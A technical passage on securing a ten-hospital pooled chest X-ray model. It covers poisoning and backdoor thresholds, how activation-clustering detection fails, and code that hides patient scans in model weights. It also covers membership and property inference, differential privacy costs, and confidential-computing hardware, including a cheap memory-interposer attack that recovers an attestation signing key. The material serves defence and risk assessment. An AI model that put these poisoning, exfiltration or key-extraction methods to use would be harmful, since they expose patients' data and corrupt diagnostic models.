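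A poisoning percentage can also amount to very few images. *BAPLe++* (2026) tests backdoors in large pretrained medical models by poisoning 5% of each dataset, including several collections of chest X-rays. It adapts the models with only 32 images for each label, so in a task with two labels, 5% is about three images. This is a realistic test of adapting a pretrained model with little data, but it can't show how many images an attacker would need to poison in a pool of 100,000.

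Attacks on models that take both images and text can fail when only a small percentage of the data is poisoned. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three attacks failed completely when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% all became reliable at about 5%. Neither experiment changed the amount of clean data, so they don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples was too low.

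Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of why larger pools may give little protection. They analyse a very simple model with one adjustable nonlinear unit and work out how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2), so a share a hundred times smaller needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

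Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible explanation of the near-constant number. It fits only roughly, because in their theory, if the number of poisoned images stays fixed, the trigger must still get slowly stronger as the pool grows. Their experiments used simple image collections and never poisoned less than 1% of a class. The ten hospitals can reasonably assume that a few hundred poisoned images could be enough for a visible trigger, and treat the claim that the number never grows as unproven for X-ray classifiers.

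| Work | Model | Too few poisoned examples | Enough | Did more clean data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Language models trained from scratch | 100 | 250 | No |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuned AI agent | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 | No, over a fourfold range |
| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* | Image and caption models | 75, above a million clean examples | 300 | Only against 75 |
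| Tamang | Chest X-ray classifier | Not found | About 47 | Not tested |

### Five thousand X-rays or 250

In the ten hospitals' pool, 5% is 5,000 X-rays, which is half of one hospital's contribution. A hospital's management would have to cooperate, or be very inattentive, for someone to falsify that many. But 250 X-rays are 0.25% of the pool and 2.5% of one hospital's images, and one technician with a short script could alter them in an afternoon.

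The two numbers come from different attacks. Contamination uses an attribute that also appears in honest hospitals' images with correct labels, and those images weaken the false link between the attribute and the attacker's label. A backdoor uses a secret trigger that appears only in the attacker's images, so the clean data contains no counterexamples. This probably explains why Hayes and Ohrimenko needed 1,000 records for a modest effect while Tamang needed about 47 for a nearly complete one. If so, recruiting more hospitals would dilute a contamination attack but might do little against a backdoor, and each new member would be another possible attacker.

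Spot checks can help against both. If a radiologist looks at 100 randomly chosen X-rays from each hospital, 1,000 in total, the sample from a hospital with 250 altered images has a 92% chance of including at least one. The check works only if the radiologist recognises an altered image. That is likely if the image shows obvious disease but is labelled "no finding", and unlikely if the label is correct and the only change is a marker that some scanners add anyway.

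Automatic detection can work well and then fail suddenly. Tamang tested a standard technique called activation clustering, which records the trained network's internal activity for all the training images with a given label and uses it to sort the images into two groups. The idea is that this activity differs when the network responds to a trigger. If the smaller group contains no more than 35% of the images with that label, the tool flags it as poisoned. On the chest X-rays, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on clean data.

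Tamang also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. With 10% of the training photographs poisoned, the same tool flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Another method Tamang tried did little better than guessing. The tool's failure appears to be due to the 35% rule. Each category has 5,000 training photographs, so adding 5,000 false ones to a single category made half of it poisoned, and neither group was small enough to flag.

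A hospital attacking a rare finding could cause the same failure with far fewer images. If it added 250 false examples to the pool's 100 genuine ones, the genuine ones would be the smaller group, at 29%, and the tool would flag them. The hospitals should therefore count each member's examples of each finding before they run such a tool. If one hospital supplies 260 of the pool's 350 cases of a rare disease, someone should ask whether it is a specialist centre, which could explain the high share.

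### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When prevention fails, the hospitals will want to know whose data caused the problem, so CalTrain keeps a record that helps trace it. After training, it passes each image through the finished model and saves the output of the second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises what the model detected. Gu and colleagues call this list a fingerprint. CalTrain stores it with the image's label, the member that supplied the image and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.

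If a doctor later finds that the model misread an X-ray, the hospitals compute that X-ray's fingerprint and look for the closest fingerprints among training images with the label the model gave. They then ask the members that supplied those images for the originals. The hash shows whether each original matches the image submitted for training, so a guilty hospital can't substitute a clean one undetected.

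Gu and colleagues tested this with a face-recognition model that other researchers had poisoned. A stamp in the corner of any photograph made the model identify the person as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, all nine of the closest training images were poisoned. For a stamped photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included poisoned images and three ordinary photographs of women mislabelled as Buckley.

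The researchers therefore checked the original collection by hand. Of the 1,000 images listed under Buckley's name, 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled and 26.0% were no longer available. These errors were probably accidental, but Gu and colleagues think they contributed to the wrong answer for Tomlinson.

Hospitals can cause similar corruption by mistake. One may map "infiltrate" to the wrong entry on the shared list, or use a labelling program that misreads doctors' notes. A hospital that uses one scanner mainly for its sickest patients may train the model to associate the scanner's marker with disease, which has the same effect as a contamination attack. Tracing can show which hospital an image came from but not whether anyone falsified it on purpose. An agreement that expels a member whenever tracing leads to its data would give honest hospitals a reason not to cooperate.

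The method has other limits. Hospitals can use it only after someone notices a wrong answer, which could take years if the attacker rarely uses the trigger. Similar fingerprints are only circumstantial evidence that an image caused the error. Gu and colleagues argue that nobody can rebuild an image from its fingerprint, but they assume that whoever steals the fingerprints doesn't also have the complete model, and all ten hospitals would hold a copy. The hospitals should store the fingerprints as securely as the X-rays. They should also agree in advance how long each member must keep the originals, because a hospital can't use a hash to check an image it has deleted.

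## Patient data leaking through the trained model

The ten hospitals could store their X-rays securely, train on uncompromised machines and still leak patient data when they release the model. Training fits the parameters to the records, so the parameters keep traces of them. Encrypting the data during training doesn't remove these traces. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), cryptography can hide each party's contribution from whoever coordinates the training, but it doesn't by itself limit what the released model reveals.

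A dishonest code supplier can enlarge these traces by deliberately writing records into the model. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, its users, including member hospitals, can learn about the records from it.

### Code that hides records in the model

In 2017 Song and colleagues measured how much training data a supplier could steal if its code ran in a sealed environment and only the finished model came out. Their simplest method hides data in the low bits of the model's parameters. Training software usually stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, and overwriting the lowest 16 bits changes its value by less than 1%. The hostile code trains a normal model, compresses and encrypts some of the training records, and writes the result into the low bits. Using 22 bits of each parameter, the researchers hid 70% of a collection of about 10,000 online posts in a model that sorted posts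 by topic, and it was as accurate as a model trained without the hostile code.

A model with 10 million parameters and 16 spare bits in each can hold 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes. A greyscale thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 bytes, so about 4,900 thumbnails would fit without compression. X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels take about a megabyte each, so only 19 would fit.

In two other methods, the supplier's code adds a term to the error measure that training reduces. In one, the term rewards parameters that correlate with the pixel values of the stolen images, so that rescaling the parameters later gives rough copies of the pictures. In the other, it rewards parameters whose signs match the bits of the stolen data, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. Programmers routinely add terms to keep parameters small, so a reviewer might take the malicious one for normal practice.

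A fourth method works even if the supplier can only send images to the finished model and see the labels it returns. The code adds made-up images to the training set, such as a black picture with one grey pixel, and gives them labels that encode the stolen data. The model memorises these labels while learning its real task. Later the supplier generates the same images, submits them and reads the labels. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces this way from a model that classified faces by gender. Each label provided only one bit, so a face of 50 by 50 pixels, at 4 bits per pixel, took 10,000 queries.

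The table compares the four methods on that gender classifier, which had about 460,000 parameters and was 97.4% accurate without tampering.

| Where the code hides the data | What the supplier needs later | Faces that fit | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bits of the parameters | The parameter file | About 460, uncompressed | −0.1 |
| Correlation between parameters and pixels | The parameter file | About 200, approximate | −0.2 |
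| Signs of the parameters | The parameter file | 25 | 0.0 |
| Labels of made-up images | Queries only | 17 | −0.5 |

### Medical scans inside exported models

Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) have since done the same with medical scans in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*. They consider a shared platform that lets outside researchers train models on hospital data and export the models but not the data. The attacker is one of those researchers, or someone using a stolen account. A neural network trained to compress images shrank CT scans to about a sixty-seventh of the size that ordinary lossless compression achieved, with hardly any visible loss. At that size, 100 scans fit in the low 16 bits of each weight of a 627-megabyte network. An attacker could get the compression network onto the platform by presenting it as an ordinary pretrained component.

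Saving each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32 would destroy most of the data hidden in the low bits. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide data that is much harder to remove. The method turns each image, an X-ray or a slice of a scan, into 512 numbers and puts them in place of some of the random numbers that training normally starts with. They have nearly the same statistics as ordinary random numbers. Training then shifts them, but the images can still be recovered.

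Storing 1,641 images in a 30-megabyte model took up about 10% of its parameters. The model's score for outlining brain tumours fell from 77.0 to 73.9, and for reading chest X-rays from 75.9 to 73.6. A hospital without a clean model for comparison would probably not notice the drop. With nearly all its parameters used, the model held 99 brain scans of 153 slices each. The images survived further training, the removal of 40% of the parameters, and rounding to 4 bits, though their quality declined. On a scale where 100 means identical, the brain images scored 83 before further training and 68 after it.

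The recovered images are approximate, and the chest X-rays scored only 64 even before anyone tried to remove them. Thellier and colleagues did not test whether the copies could be used to identify a patient or support a diagnosis. But approximate copies may be enough for a thief who wants scans to train a rival model.

Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, improved the query-only attack. Their tampered code trains a model to return a particular stored image, or a piece of one, when an input carries a pattern that encodes that item's index number. The attacker goes through the numbers in sequence and collects all the images. A model that outlines regions in brain scans already outputs a full picture for each query, so one query can return a whole stored image. Their brain-scan model memorised its entire training set of about 3,000 images, while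 its accuracy at outlining fell by 4.2%.

A classifier leaks much more slowly because it returns only a few scores. With ten scores per query, the attacker gets a patch of 3 by 3 pixels each time and would need over 116,000 queries to recover one X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The page-number patterns are also easy to spot, though Luzon and colleagues expect later attackers to disguise them.

### Testing whether a patient was in the pool

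Membership inference needs no tampering. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones, especially if they have overfitted to the quirks of their training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic version of the attack. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data it controls, notes how confident each one is about records inside and outside its training set, and uses these examples to train a classifier that predicts whether a model trained on a given record.

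A more exact test deals with one record at a time. The attacker trains, say, 128 shadow models, half with the record and half without, and fits a bell curve to each half's errors on that record. The attacker then measures the real model's error on the record and checks which curve makes that error more likely. According to the same 2026 paper, older tests without this refinement substantially understate how much models leak.

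Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, ran the exact test for membership in the training data on models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, the test found 7% of members overall. Among the 5% of photographs that were easiest to detect, it found 73%, but among the hardest 5% it did no better than chance. The easiest to detect were mostly outliers, such as a bird mislabeled as a cat. In a hospital pool, the outliers would include patients with rare diseases.

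Even a good test can mislead an attacker if few of the X-rays checked are in the pool. If one in fifty is, a positive result would be right only about 59% of the time at the rates above.

Researchers disagree about how serious a threat membership inference is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attack is a genuine threat only if it is almost always right, works at reasonable cost on accurate models that haven't overfitted, and reveals something sensitive. It adds that the data rarely meet the conditions for such a threat. The attacker usually needs to have the record already. A hospital that holds a patient's X-ray and learns that it was also in a general pool finds out only that the patient visited one of the ten hospitals. But if the pool contained only patients from an addiction clinic, learning that a patient's record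 was in it would reveal a diagnosis.

Models trained on written records may need a different test. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes prompting such a model with part of a patient's history to see whether the rest was in its training data. It considers a successful guess a serious risk if the details in the prompt point to one individual, and an attack that needed far less prior knowledge much more worrying. Hospitals auditing a model could likewise record how much an attacker must know beforehand, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

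### Poisoning that exposes other hospitals' patients

A member hospital can test much more accurately whether a particular image was in the training set if it also corrupts a few of its own images. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of a target photograph to the training set, all with the same wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training set, it becomes an outlier and affects the model much more than it would without the copies.

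For one photograph of a ship, the untampered model's confidence in the right answer was 99.99% to 100% when the photograph was in the training set and 99.98% to 100% when it wasn't. After an attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training set, the confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% with the original and 0% to 2.4% without it. An attacker who saw a confidence of 10% would know that the original was in the training set.

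With eight copies per target, or 0.03% of the training data, the test found 59% of members instead of 7%, at the same 0.1% false alarm rate. In the one-in-fifty example, a positive result would now be right about 92% of the time. The attack also exposed typical photographs. With four copies each, the test found 43% of the photographs that had been hardest to detect. The attacker could skip most of the shadow model training, because one confidence threshold now worked for nearly every target.

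Eight false images are 0.08% of what one of the ten hospitals contributes. A radiologist who checked 100 random images from that hospital would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one of them. A computer search for near-identical X-rays should be more likely to find them, unless the attacker alters each copy enough to evade it.

The attacker needs the target's image, or a similar-looking one, before training starts. Using a similar image cut the detection rate by a factor of less than 1.6, but the test used small photographs, so it doesn't show whether an earlier X-ray of the same patient would be close enough. A hospital could also target only a limited number of people, because the false images make the model less accurate. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 photographs at once with up to 4,000 false images, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.

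They also simulated two institutions with equal shares of the data, one of which gave all its records the same label. That made every record of the other institution somewhat easier to detect. To find half of the other's records, the attacker had to wrongly flag 3% of records that weren't in the training data, compared with 24% without poisoning. No hospital in a ten-hospital pool controls half the data, but a hospital that joined a two-party project would face this risk.

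### Inferring a hospital's patient mix

A model can also reveal facts about a whole institution, such as the share of its patients who are poor. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) studied a member that follows all the rules and can only query the finished model. In the main experiments, two parties contributed 2,000 records each. The attacking party knew that either one-third or two-thirds of its partner's records had some attribute, and had to guess which.

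The attacker trained 100 shadow models, half on data with one split and half on data with the other, and sent each the same set of up to 1,000 ordinary records. A simple classifier learned to recognise the split from a model's answers to all the records. The attacker then sent the same records to the real model.

Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On health insurance records, where the model predicted whether patients would spend time in hospital, the attack identified the split of men and women 61% of the time and the split between patients with few and many claims 75% of the time. On US census records, it identified the income split 98% of the time. Deleting the attribute before training barely helped, because the attack could infer it from other columns. Without the income column, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

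These conditions favour an attacker. In practice, a hospital in a pool of ten would see the other nine's data mixed together and would rarely be choosing between two known splits. The risk is higher when one hospital joins an existing pool, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko found that the last party to join exposes more than those already there. The ten hospitals could avoid this by admitting new members in groups.

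Simple models can leak more than complex ones. In the same study, attacks on logistic regression, a basic statistical model common in medicine, succeeded more often on average than attacks on small neural networks. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) presents an attack that identifies which published groups of patients were used to train LORIS, a logistic regression model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. A group may be the patients in a small study, with a rare type of cancer or from one institution.

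### Reviewing the code and limiting access

Code review works best against the crudest attacks. A reviewer may notice a program that edits parameters after training, but may miss an extra term in the error measure or a few odd images among thousands of artificially varied ones. The hospitals can make review easier by using widely known training software, writing the few project-specific parts themselves, and refusing pretrained components of unknown origin.

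They can also limit the space for hidden data by choosing the smallest model that does the job, and check the exported file for extra entries. Li and colleagues recommend that the data owner run the last rounds of training itself, which changes every parameter. Thellier and colleagues' images survived two or three further passes through the data, so this protection is weaker than it seemed in 2025. They suggest instead shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, which would scramble the hidden codes without changing the model's answers. Nobody seems to have tested this against an attacker who expects it.

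Adding random noise to the finished parameters did not work well either. Li and colleagues found that noise weak enough to keep the model useful also left the stolen scans usable if the attacker had stored them in a more noise-resistant form. That form took up 30 to 40 times more space, so a 626-megabyte model could hold only 4 CT scans or 42 MRI scans, though leaking even those is a breach.

If the model stays on a server that only answers queries, no one can read its parameters. The hospitals can also return a bare label instead of detailed scores, refuse inputs that don't look like X-rays, and limit how many queries each user sends. These limits would block an attack that needs 170,000 strange images, but would do little against the attack on a hospital's patient mix, which uses fewer than 1,000 ordinary records. Someone must also run the server, and none of the ten hospitals can keep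 a copy of the model they paid for.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal regardless of how clever the attacker is. The idea is to add randomness to training so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record had been missing. Let M be the training procedure and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible models,

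Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This ε is unrelated to the deterrence factor in the discussion of covert parties. The number δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of records, so for the ten hospitals it would be below 0.00001.

The definition limits membership inference. A test that wrongly flags a fraction f of non-members can find at most e^ε × f + δ of the members. With f at 0.1%, an ε of 1 caps detection at about 0.27%, an ε of 3 at 2% and an ε of 6 at 40%. At an ε of 9 the formula allows more than 100%, so it gives no protection at that false-alarm rate. According to *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), medical imaging studies commonly treat any ε below 10 as private. Known attacks usually find far fewer members than these limits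 allow, but a promise of "differential privacy" in a tender guarantees very little without a value for ε.

The usual method, called DP-SGD, changes each training step. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, describe it as follows:

1. The software draws a random batch of records and works out separately how each one would adjust the parameters.
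2. It shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed size C, so that no record can have more than a set influence.
3. It averages the adjustments and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It applies the noisy average to the model and repeats.

Every step adds some privacy loss, and an accounting method computes the total, ε. The noise must stay secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. Hostile code could also leave the noise out, so the hospitals need evidence that the software added it.

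The method limits each record's influence just as well when the pool contains false data. It therefore also defends against Tramèr and colleagues' poisoning attack, which works by giving one record an unusually large influence.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant figures for the ten hospitals. The team trained networks to recognise five findings, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. Four collections had between 77,870 and 137,902 training images each, close to the size of the hospitals' pool. The table shows average scores on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect network scores 100.

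| What the network had learned from before private training | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Web images, without labels | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Other chest X-rays, themselves protected | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Other chest X-rays, unprotected | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |

A network's pretraining data affects its performance under private training more than the strictness of the privacy setting does. A network pretrained on chest X-rays lost 4.1 points with private training at ε = 9 and only 0.9 more at ε = 1, so hospitals with such a model might as well choose the stricter setting. A network pretrained on everyday photographs lost 17.8 points at ε = 1, and on the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, it fell from 88.5 to 59.4.

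The best starting model was trained on 153,255 X-rays of other patients, without privacy protection for them. Protecting them as well lowered performance by another 4.9 points at the strict setting. A project that advertises a private model should therefore specify whose records the guarantee covers. In this study, the guarantee applies to each X-ray separately. If a patient has five X-rays in the pool, the limit on what the model reveals about that patient could be five times as loose, with an ε of 5 instead of 1.

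Average scores may also hide larger losses for small groups. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found that strict privacy often caused severe losses in under-represented types of data, and that most studies didn't compare patient groups. These losses occur because unusual records tend to produce the large adjustments that DP-SGD shrinks. If a finding appears in only a hundred of the pool's X-rays, the model has to learn it from those images, and the noise can easily drown them out. Before accepting the private model, the hospitals should ask for its score on each rare finding and at each hospital.

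### Hiding a whole hospital

The same definition can protect an institution if D and D′ differ by one hospital's entire data. The released model would then reveal almost nothing about any one hospital, including its patient mix, but this is very hard to achieve with ten members.

A guarantee for single records also covers groups of records, but it weakens in proportion to the group's size. An ε of 1 for each X-ray becomes an ε of 10,000 for a hospital's 10,000 X-rays, which is effectively no limit. Getting an ε of 1 for the hospital this way would require an ε of 0.0001 for each X-ray. According to *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024), record-level protection implies protection of a whole institution only if the record-level parameters are small enough.

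The direct method is to treat each hospital's combined adjustment as a single record, shrink it to a size C and add noise. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (Jiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the noise that remains in the average as z × C / N, where N is the number of contributors and z depends on the desired privacy. When the protected unit is one X-ray, N is the number of images in a batch, and the hospitals can make it 1,000 by renting more memory. When the unit is a hospital, N is 10, and for the same z the noise is a hundred times larger relative to C. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that random batches help hide a single record, because most steps don't use it, but that institutions normally take part in every step and so don't get this benefit.

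Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in federated learning, but the same arithmetic applies to pooled data. With 20 simulated hospitals, a model that detected bleeding in brain scans scored 90.9 without differential privacy and 66.8 with it at an ε of 37, on a scale where 50 is guessing. With six real sources of prostate scans, the score for outlining the prostate fell from 87.7 to 13.6 out of 100 at an ε of 119. The private models were close to useless, and the guarantee at such values of ε was practically meaningless.

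They improved the brain-scan score to about 81 by splitting each hospital into several smaller contributors, which raises N, the number of contributors. They argue that this preserves the privacy guarantee, but the noise then hides only one part of a hospital's data at a time. By the group privacy rule, the protection for a whole hospital split into ten parts could be ten times weaker.

Liu and colleagues question whether hospitals themselves need to be hidden, since privacy law protects patients and a hospital's membership of a project is often public. They propose that each institution set its own ε for its individual records, so a hospital under stricter rules could choose stronger protection. This seems sensible for the ten hospitals, though it leaves their patient mix exposed. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a guarantee for individual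 records doesn't protect properties of an institution's whole dataset. A hospital that regards its share of uninsured patients as a trade secret would have to rely on an agreement that members won't probe the model for it, or contribute a sample of its records chosen to hide the real proportions.

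## Hardware that keeps the cloud operator out

In an ordinary cloud, an engineer with administrator rights can copy the ten hospitals' X-rays while the model trains on them, even if the stored files are encrypted. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by keeping the decrypted images in a protected part of the hardware.

The two main versions for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the provider's software that runs many virtual machines on one computer and can normally read and change everything inside them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to swap, replay or move the encrypted data. The provider can still switch the machine off, so the hospitals depend on their contract to ensure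 that the job finishes.

### From agreed code to finished model

For the ten hospitals, a protected training run would go like this:

1. The hospitals agree on the training program. Each works out the program's measurement, a hash of the exact software that should be in the protected machine when it starts.
2. Each hospital encrypts its 10,000 X-rays with its own key and uploads them to ordinary storage. The provider holds the files but can't read them.
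3. The provider starts the program in a protected virtual machine. The processor measures what has loaded and signs the result, along with its firmware version, using a key that derives from a secret inside the chip. This signed statement is the attestation report.
4. Each hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches its own, and that the firmware is recent.
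5. A hospital that is satisfied sends its decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.
6. The program decrypts the images, trains the model and releases only the finished parameters.

The hospitals should send a random number with each request and require the report to include it, so that the provider can't reuse an old report. The report should also cover the certificate for the encrypted connection. Otherwise, as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes, an attacker can pass on a genuine report from one machine while the hospital is connected to another.

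The procedure protects the model as well as the images. If a rogue engineer replaced the code that generates random numbers, the measurement would change and the ten hospitals would withhold their keys. But a matching measurement shows only that the agreed program is running. That program may still hide patient records in the model, and a member may submit false X-rays. Someone therefore has to read the code before step 1. In the hospitals' managed service, that code belongs to the cloud provider, the party they are trying to keep out.

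### Citadel and the supplier's secrets

A supplier may not want ten hospitals to study its training methods, so Citadel, a 2021 system by Zhang and colleagues, shows members only part of the code. It separates that part from the rest with SGX, an older Intel design that protects a section of memory, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine.

In Citadel, each hospital has its own training enclave, which decrypts its images and calculates how they would change the model's parameters. The hospital can inspect all the code that runs there. The supplier's private code runs in a separate aggregator enclave, which combines the changes from all the hospitals and updates the model.

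The changes from a single hospital can reveal its images, so the aggregator must not see them separately. An administrative enclave, whose code everyone can inspect, gives each training enclave a random number, called a mask, to add to each change. The masks add up to zero across the hospitals. Suppose three hospitals' changes to a parameter are 4, −1 and 6, and their masks are 50, −80 and 30. The aggregator receives 54, −81 and 36, which reveal nothing about any one hospital but add up to 9, as the real changes do.

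The aggregator is the main weakness in the ten hospitals' setup. Only the supplier checks the code that runs there, and that code sets the model's parameters, so a malicious supplier could plant a backdoor without seeing any X-rays. Zhang and colleagues assume that the supplier would not do this. They also leave out attacks that infer protected data from side effects such as timing.

Citadel was also short of protected memory. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small image model in a single enclave, it ran up to 17 times slower than normal, because the enclave had only 168 megabytes of fast protected memory. A batch of 100 full-size X-rays would fill about 100 megabytes before any calculation began. With the work spread over as many as 32 training enclaves, Citadel ran 9% to 73% slower than the same system without protection. The largest slowdown was for a model for diagnosing diabetic eye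 disease, with 15.9 million parameters and images only 96 pixels wide.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Citadel ran on ordinary processors, but hospitals now train image models on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100, a Hopper GPU.

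The GPU can provide this protection only together with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. When the machine starts, the GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware. The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and they use these keys to encrypt the data they exchange over the connection between the chips, which the provider could otherwise tap. The GPU decrypts the images on arrival and keeps them unencrypted in its own memory so that it can compute on them. That memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, and reaching it would probably damage the chip.

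NVIDIA also burns a unique identity key into each GPU, which lets the GPU produce its own attestation report. The hospitals have two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the protected virtual machine can also control the GPU, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection undermines NVIDIA's as well.

### What the hospitals still have to trust

Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one. The hospitals no longer need to trust the provider's administrators, its hypervisor or its other customers, but they still have to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its master keys safe, issues genuine certificates and has no exploitable flaw in its firmware. If they use a GPU, they have to trust NVIDIA in much the same way.

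Outsiders can't easily check that this trust is justified. Most of the software behind NVIDIA's protection is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work from patents and intercepted messages, and they couldn't establish which of two components on the chip sets up the protected mode. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also all American, so a French hospital that moved its data from Microsoft to a French host would still depend on an American company to make the chip and vouch for it.

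The hospitals must also decide who checks the reports. In Citadel, they verify one open-source service that runs in its own enclave, and that service then checks the other enclaves and releases the keys. Cloud companies offer such services too, but a hospital that uses its own provider's service relies on the provider to vouch for itself. Speed does not justify this, since Sakurai's measurements imply that the standard software checks an Intel report in about 14 milliseconds.

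### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with and without protection on one computer with eight B200 GPUs, the generation after Hopper. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they also report unfavorable results.

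| Job | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs | 13.95 seconds per step | 15.8 seconds | 13% more time |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% more time |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parts at a time, eight GPUs | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% more time |
| Running a finished 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | 2,458 word fragments per second | 2,420 | 1.5% less output |
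| Running a finished 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, unmodified software | 11,137 word fragments per second | 6,805 | 39% less output |

The protection barely slows the calculations themselves. In training, the extra time comes from encrypting the data GPUs send one another, which software can't avoid. When the researchers ran a finished model, nearly all of the large slowdown came from software that left the GPU idle while it waited for encrypted data transfers. After they changed that software, the slowdown on a single GPU fell below 1%. A hospital that gets a quote for running a protected model should therefore ask which software the bidder measured.

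An X-ray model would probably be small enough to train on one GPU, which should avoid most of the overhead of communication between GPUs, though Asad and Grunseid didn't test this. The images would still have to reach the GPU over the encrypted connection, which carried 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 without protection. At a megabyte per X-ray, sending all 100,000 would take about 29 seconds instead of 2, a small delay if a training pass through the pool takes many minutes.

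The overhead could be larger for a project the size of Epic's. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several computers, where the protection blocks the fast route that GPUs normally use to exchange data. They also left out the time needed to start a protected machine and check its reports. For training on one computer, though, about a tenth more computing time seems a modest tradeoff for keeping patient images away from the provider's administrators.

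### Listening to the memory

When Intel and AMD server processors encrypt protected memory, the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted output, so someone who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats. Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this in *TEE.fail*, an attack they disclosed in October 2025 and presented at a security conference in 2026.

Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

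The researchers' main target was the key that Intel's software uses to sign attestations for a machine. For each signature, the software picks a secret number k, fills a small table with values it will need, and looks up entries according to successive pieces of k. The interposer recorded each entry's ciphertext as the software wrote the table. When the software later read an entry, the researchers matched its ciphertext to one they had recorded and learned that piece of k.

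An attacker who knows k can compute the signing key. A signature contains two numbers, r and s, which satisfy s × k = h + r × d, where h is a hash of the signed message and d is the signing key. (The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number, as on a clock face.) The attacker now knows every value except d and can solve for it. The researchers needed to observe only one signature, on a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date.

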